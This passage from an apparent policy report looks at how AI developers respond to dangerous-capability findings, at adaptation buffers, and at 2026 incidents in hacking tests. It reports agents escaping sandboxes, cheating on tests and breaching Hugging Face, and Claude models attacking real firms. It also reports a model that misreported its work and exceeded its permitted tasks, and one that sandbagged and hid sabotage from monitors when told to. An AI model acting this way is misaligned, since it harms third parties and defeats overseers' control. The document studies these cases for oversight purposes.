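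Three months earlier, a warning had led to no such upgrade. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, could help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic released the model under ASL-2 and later said it had not required ASL-3. That may have been correct, but it was the company's own judgement, made while it was hurrying to keep pace with competitors.

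OpenAI's early cases were similar to that of Opus 4. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it gave the High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a web browser and other tools. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first with High capability in cybersecurity.

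Models described as "safeguarded" can have very different levels of protection, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, High for biology. On prompts designed to trick models into giving high-risk biological help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8%. The comparison overstates the older model's weakness, because OpenAI used attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models and switched off the filters that protect the public product. Still, someone who knew only that both models were rated High and had safeguards would miss a large difference.

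By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, a High rating had become routine, and the company applied the safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6. This is how a threshold system should work if the safeguards are good enough. It also means that a finding that once prompted a special announcement now raises little doubt about whether to release the model, as Leicht feared.

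### One model with two levels of access

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a partner's report of a way around its safeguards, not a new finding by Anthropic. The report exposed a weakness in splitting one model into a restricted version, Mythos 5, and a public version, Fable 5. The public version still has the dangerous abilities, so anyone who gets around its safeguards has something close to the restricted version.

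### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented response to a finding of dangerous capability so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

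OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, so the company introduced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights and automatic monitoring of Astra's actions and written reasoning. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

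It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the finding caused. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the finding as reasons for moving more carefully. It also reported delaying parts of Astra's release by "several weeks" but did not give the original date, so outsiders can't work out the exact length of the delay.

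OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra's perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. On 20 flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them, it succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol.

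OpenAI's specialists also tested Astra on real software. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could take over a computer when the user opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, only partly supported the finding. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Attacking hardened targets is part of OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI reported such attacks in its own tests but withheld the product names and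 configurations to protect systems that might still have the flaws, so outsiders can't easily compare the two sets of results.

### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

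In the company's tests, with ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A restriction can therefore remove most of a model's usefulness for a dangerous task while the rest of the product stays on sale. But the tests measured whether the model would help with legitimate security work, and someone determined to misuse it would try to disguise the request or defeat the safeguards.

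Astra refused 91.5% of cyber prompts designed to do that, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still worked. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI has further filters on the public product and can ban accounts. Four private companies that attacked the full set of safeguards found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with writing exploits and added protections against them.

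SecureBio, an independent non-profit that studies biological threats, also tested the biological safeguards. The protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the extra protection also blocked more legitimate requests, with the share of harmless requests allowed falling from 99% to 95.3%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's similar warning that its cyber safeguards might interrupt ordinary tasks, including some unrelated to security.

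### Doubts about whether Astra was safe to release

OpenAI also had to protect against Astra attacking systems on its own initiative. The company's main argument was that Astra was better aligned than earlier models. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

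According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. When OpenAI replayed a set of internal programming tasks, Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of them, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

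Monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss, but OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra, when told to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide acts of sabotage. Because OpenAI had to instruct Astra to do these things, the results don't show that it tends to do them. OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers also doesn't cover one of the ways programmers can connect to the model, and it may intervene only after a harmful action.

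Transformer concluded that the GPT-6 Astra system card described a model that researchers couldn't understand or confidently control. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of problems in everyday tasks, and criticizes Anthropic for the same practice. OpenAI partly conceded the point six days after the release, when it revised the card to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

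One advantage of OpenAI publishing its account is that others can raise these objections. But the company alone decided that its safeguards were sufficient. Its evidence that the safeguards would stop outsiders from misusing Astra was stronger than its evidence about how the model would behave unprompted.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved Astra's successor less than four weeks after releasing Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

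Mint reports another improvement in the model, which was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also make the agent more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. OpenAI had to choose between increasing usefulness and reducing that risk.

This case contrasts with that of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released one model that it had rated Critical for hacking, but withheld another because of how it behaved. Safeguards may explain part of the difference, since a company can block hacking requests from the public more easily than it can stop a model from misreporting its own work. Incentives probably matter too, because an agent that misreports its work hurts the customers who pay for it, while most victims of a cyberattack would be strangers to the developer.

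Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI less than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have, because the company could keep selling the older model. On 29 September, the day after news of the decision, OpenAI published safety information for "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

The decision still restricted OpenAI, which gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference even though nobody outside the company had the power to make it do so. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain saying that the company wants to develop models safely but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. That standard applies to public release, so the decision does not by itself rule out use inside the company.

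### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Amodei disclosed three delays in his essay of 30 November. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Finally, it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Some coverage conflated these delays, but the widely reported figure of six weeks applies to the training delay, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear.

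The pause in releases is the closest of the three to a response to a finding. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic held back the models because its safeguards were deficient, which was more than its published policy required.

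No finding prompted the delay in training, which Amodei described as a precaution. He denied that any incident, or credible fear of one, had caused it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The six-week delay is substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

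Anthropic announced this 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had new reasons to worry about investors. That counts against the view that voluntary restraint ends as soon as it becomes expensive. But the company didn't name the models it was holding back or publish the classifiers' scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or how much revenue the pause cost. Anthropic had also kept releasing other models in the months before, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Amodei argued in the same essay that voluntary commitments were not enough and that regulators should be able to stop unsafe training and releases, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

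### Releases with no published finding

Every release in the table was restricted in some way. This may be because developers who find a dangerous capability nearly always do something about it. It may also be because developers who intend to do nothing have little reason to publish the finding, or even to run the test.

The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap. Half of the developers in Ho and Berg's review had published nothing to show whether they ran biological tests, and a dangerous model that nobody tests would not appear in a list like this one. Some of these developers also publish their models' weights, so if a government institute later found a dangerous capability, the developers could restrict only their next model.

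This makes the record look better than it is. The record comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish unusually detailed safety reports, so it can't show what the rest of the industry does. Their restrictions may also protect the public less than their own figures suggest, because malicious users can switch to other developers' models.

### Did these responses reduce harm?

The cases are some evidence that test findings change what developers do. Opus 4 got stronger protections than Sonnet 4, and Astra got stronger ones than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In each comparison, the same company released the models at about the same time and restricted the more dangerous one more tightly.

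Six of the eight entries in the table are releases that followed a finding of dangerous capability, and the developer applied some restriction in all six. These six cases don't show that the probability of restriction in the product rule is close to 1. Even if they were a random sample of independent cases, a true inaction rate of 39% would produce six restrictions out of six about 5% of the time. The cases are neither random nor independent, since two companies made all the decisions and chose what to publish.

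The developers might also have applied some of the restrictions without a test. Anthropic was preparing ASL-3 before it had results for Opus 4, and no finding prompted its delay in training in November 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He believed that the delay had real commercial consequences. Restraint that comes from general caution, as in that case, cannot be credited to testing, but nobody has seen how a developer that tested a model would have released it without the test.

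The effect on harm is even harder to establish, because the most important harms are rare. Suppose an unrestricted model would have a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in its first year, and safeguards cut this to 1%. A year with no such catastrophe would then be 98% likely without the safeguards and 99% likely with them, so it would be almost no evidence that the safeguards had halved the risk.

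Researchers could learn more from smaller harms, such as attempts to write malicious software, which are common enough to count. Developers already keep records of blocked requests and banned accounts. These counts could still mislead, because better monitoring finds more misuse and people banned by one company may move to another company's model. OpenAI's comparison of ordinary access with Daybreak Blue is the closest to a direct measurement, because it keeps the model the same and changes only the restriction. It shows that the restriction blocks most requests for working exploits from people who ask openly, but it doesn't show how many attackers the restriction stops.

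## Does an early warning give defenders enough time?

A developer can't keep a dangerous capability scarce for long by restricting its own model, because other companies eventually build models with the same capability. An early warning can still reduce harm if defenders use the delay to prepare. The best evidence comes from software security, where a warning in April 2026 led defenders to fix many flaws. But an open-weight model with many of the same capabilities came out long before they had finished.

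### The case for using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation indefinitely. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of ability costs less. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. To keep a capability from terrorists, a government would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

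Toner would rather use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a leading model showing a capability and that capability becoming widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could warn power companies about AI-driven attacks, build better defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

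Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. For a virus designed with AI, that might mean screening DNA orders, handing out masks and treating the sick. In the earlier formula for expected harm, these measures lower each attacker's chance of success and the damage from each success, even if the number of attackers stays the same.

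### Comparing two times

Let S be the time from detecting a dangerous capability until it is freely available, and D the time from detection until defences are in place. Defenders finish first if D is shorter than S. If D is longer, people are exposed for D − S.

A warning that comes too late to prevent all exposure can still shorten it. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare and the capability becomes freely available in six. If they start on the day of the finding, people are exposed for three months, compared with nine if they wait until the capability is freely available. The warning saves six months of exposure. In general, it saves the shorter of the time the capability takes to spread (S) and the time defenders need (D).

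This assumes that defenders hear of the finding immediately. If the developer keeps it private for four months, defenders finish four months later and people are exposed for seven months instead of three. The same happens if the tests detect the capability four months late.

It also assumes that somebody restricts the model. If the developer releases it openly on the day of the finding, S is zero and the warning gives defenders no extra time. Defenders who can adapt therefore still need containment, but their adaptation makes a temporary, voluntary restriction more valuable, because software flaws fixed during the restriction stay fixed after it ends.

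Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay the spread of a capability with limited, targeted restrictions, or testers can forecast the capability sooner. She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are a natural way to estimate S, since users can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the past record of the best models of any kind. On an index that combines many benchmarks, open-weight models were four months behind on average.

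This method counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The true lag may be longer because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5,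 which was almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they include no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be closer to the leading models than its figures show. More importantly, GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match those jumps.

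Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then published them.

How closely GLM-5.3 matches Anthropic's models is disputed. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own scores, which nobody had independently verified. GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at identifying flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can, and that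 simple tricks got round its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous.

Less than five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the summary of an October analysis puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the leading models on hacking. If Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's release, that model matched the leaders of early 2026 but was still slightly behind Mythos Preview. Even with the longer lag, defenders had only months to prepare.

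### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the first to get access.

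Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in one month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model also found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

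In this case, Anthropic gave defenders a tool as well as a warning. If it had announced only that its model was good at hacking, Mozilla would have known to look for flaws but not where to find them.

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than three months later.

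### Why most of the reported flaws remain open

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

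| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

The share patched is low partly because many of the reports are recent. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for two months.

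This seems to conflict with another of Anthropic's figures, that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But that average counts only patched flaws, so it leaves out the ones that maintainers have not got to. Maintainers can fix a flaw quickly once they give it their attention, but the backlog shows that they have little to spare. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

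Checking the findings also takes time. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 6,009 to be real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers. It reported another 3,225 without outside review, and some of those may be false alarms.

The record looks worse than it is for several reasons. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic probably misses some patches. They may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing, for instance because an attacker couldn't normally reach it. And companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. However, Anthropic did not report in May how many of their 10,000 serious flaws the Glasswing partners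 had fixed, so the programme's main benefit is hard to measure.

### What critics said about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data", since almost none of the flaws had patches. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic says the details would help attackers until users have installed the patches. To let others check its claims later, it publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding, and reveals the finding when the disclosure period ends. But in June VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found that Anthropic had left ten findings unrevealed past its own 90-day deadline.

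In a later VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but its ledger listed only 202. Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious the flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

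If the maintainers are right, both the backlog and the capability that justified the warning are less dangerous than Anthropic's totals imply. Either way, most of the reported flaws are still unpatched.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were therefore finding the same flaws, and attackers may be finding them too. Each week that a confirmed flaw waits in Anthropic's queue reduces the time that the early warning gives defenders.

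### Publishing a flaw helps both sides

Security researchers have long faced a dilemma similar to that of AI testers. Publishing a software flaw pressures the maker to fix it but also shows attackers where to look. Researchers usually compromise, as Anthropic does, by telling the maker privately and publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

Economists have measured both effects. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks on it, which then gradually declined. Attackers can compare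 the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't yet updated.

AI makes that comparison faster and cheaper. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

D therefore has to include both the time maintainers take to write a patch and the time users take to install it. Between a patch's release and its installation, users can be in more danger than before, because the patch reveals the flaw to anyone with a capable model. Getting patches installed sooner may do more good than finding many more flaws.

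The research on software also gives some support to publishing findings about AI models, since publicity gets companies to act. But a published software flaw usually has a specific fix, while a model's skill at hacking does not, so announcing that skill may put pressure on everyone without making clear what they should do.

### Who gets the head start

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security professionals fuller access to GPT-6 Astra. Unlike Glasswing, it runs alongside the public release of a more restricted version. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI was already preparing a "trusted access program" in December 2025, after its models' success rate in hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI was also testing Aardvark, an AI agent that finds flaws and proposes patches.

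Mythos Preview's first users had about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. To use Mythos Preview during that time, an attacker would have had to steal the model or misuse a partner's account. OpenAI began selling the restricted version of Astra 27 days after its first warning. For most of the time since that warning, Daybreak users have therefore been ahead of attackers only to the extent that the public version's safeguards hold. However, OpenAI gave up much less revenue than it would have by withholding the model, which makes this kind of restriction easier to sustain voluntarily.

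Limited access also leaves out many defenders. Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, while Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Z.ai used this point to justify releasing GLM-5.3, arguing that a few companies should not decide which security teams get such tools. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders too.

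Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from an open release, because an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to repair every important system without interrupting the services that depend on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* raises the objection that attackers can adapt to a new model in a week, but hospitals can't.

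### Defences that take longer than a patch

A lag of four to seven months is short compared with the time biological defences need. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines faster than any previous vaccine, yet about 11 months passed between January 2020, when the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that December, when Britain first authorised a vaccine. Most of the world waited longer for doses.

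A warning about an AI model is also less specific than a genetic sequence. It might show that novices could soon make a dangerous virus, but not which virus they would choose. Toner therefore favours defences that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, broad-spectrum antivirals and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Some of these could take many years to develop, so a buffer of a few months would only be enough to start work on them.

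Screening orders for synthetic DNA needs less new science. A supplier checks whether the sequence a customer wants belongs to a dangerous organism, and can refuse to make it. But screening works well only if nearly all suppliers take part, since an attacker can go to one that doesn't. It also depends on political support, because a new government can undo a screening rule but not a patch that is already installed. Toner's example is a set of rules under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

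The buffer for biology may differ in length from the one for hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. If the two are similar, defenders will have to begin most preparations against biological threats before any test shows the capability. In that case, a finding is most useful for speeding up work already under way.

Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. Several new threats might arrive at once, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would reduce S to almost nothing. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, which societies have a long record of adapting to. She is much less confident that a buffer would help with machines more capable than their makers, which no society has adapted to before.

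## Can testing itself cause harm when the test environment is not contained?

Yes. In 2026, during hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models attacked real organisations and people who had no part in the tests. The known damage was modest, mainly stolen credentials and data. A more capable model with the same opportunities could have done much more harm.

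### Why a capability test is hazardous

Testers give a model tools and remove its safeguards to see the most it can do. They do this before release, when nobody yet knows which safeguards the model needs, so a model under test can have fewer safeguards than any version the public will use.

Hacking tests carry a danger that most biology tests don't, because the model carries out the attack itself instead of only answering questions or giving advice. The attack is harmless only because the target is inside a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from everything else. If the sandbox has a way out, the model can attack real targets.

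OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes measuring how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Tests without these protections are therefore a poor guide to how the ordinary product behaves, though they may be a better guide to how a stolen model would behave without them.

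### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they all shared a service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, reached the internet through it and used it to leave messages for one another.

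The agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the tasks, and reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused the accounts or software of customers at two other companies, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

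Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents already had the right answer from cheating, but kept going because they had read that the scorer also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

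OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

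Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decision on 27 June was a case of detection without containment inside one company. Staff knew that agents were misusing the shared service and could have ended the run, but they let it continue. The people who handled the crash in July hadn't realized that agents were communicating, although colleagues had noticed it weeks before.

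### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, it broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so they could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

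In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

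In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that the first review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal activity and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic at first treated these mainly as operational failures, because the models had said in their written reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. Anthropic had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

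Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in ways that justified finishing the task. Clearer instructions therefore seem a weak substitute for a closed connection. They might have helped in one case, because Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised an attack.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

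AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but nothing stopped the agents from reaching other people's systems over the internet.

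In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

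Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind. Because the runs weren't independent, these figures don't mean that Mythos 5 would misbehave in a fifth of all such tests.

As at OpenAI, some tasks looked impossible, because a mistake in the instructions for some runs suggested that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had never told the agents to leave real targets alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It had also judged open internet access acceptable for those weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision soon enough.

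### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Incident | Activity began | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July, for the breach itself | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role disclosed on 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
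| AISI | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | August |

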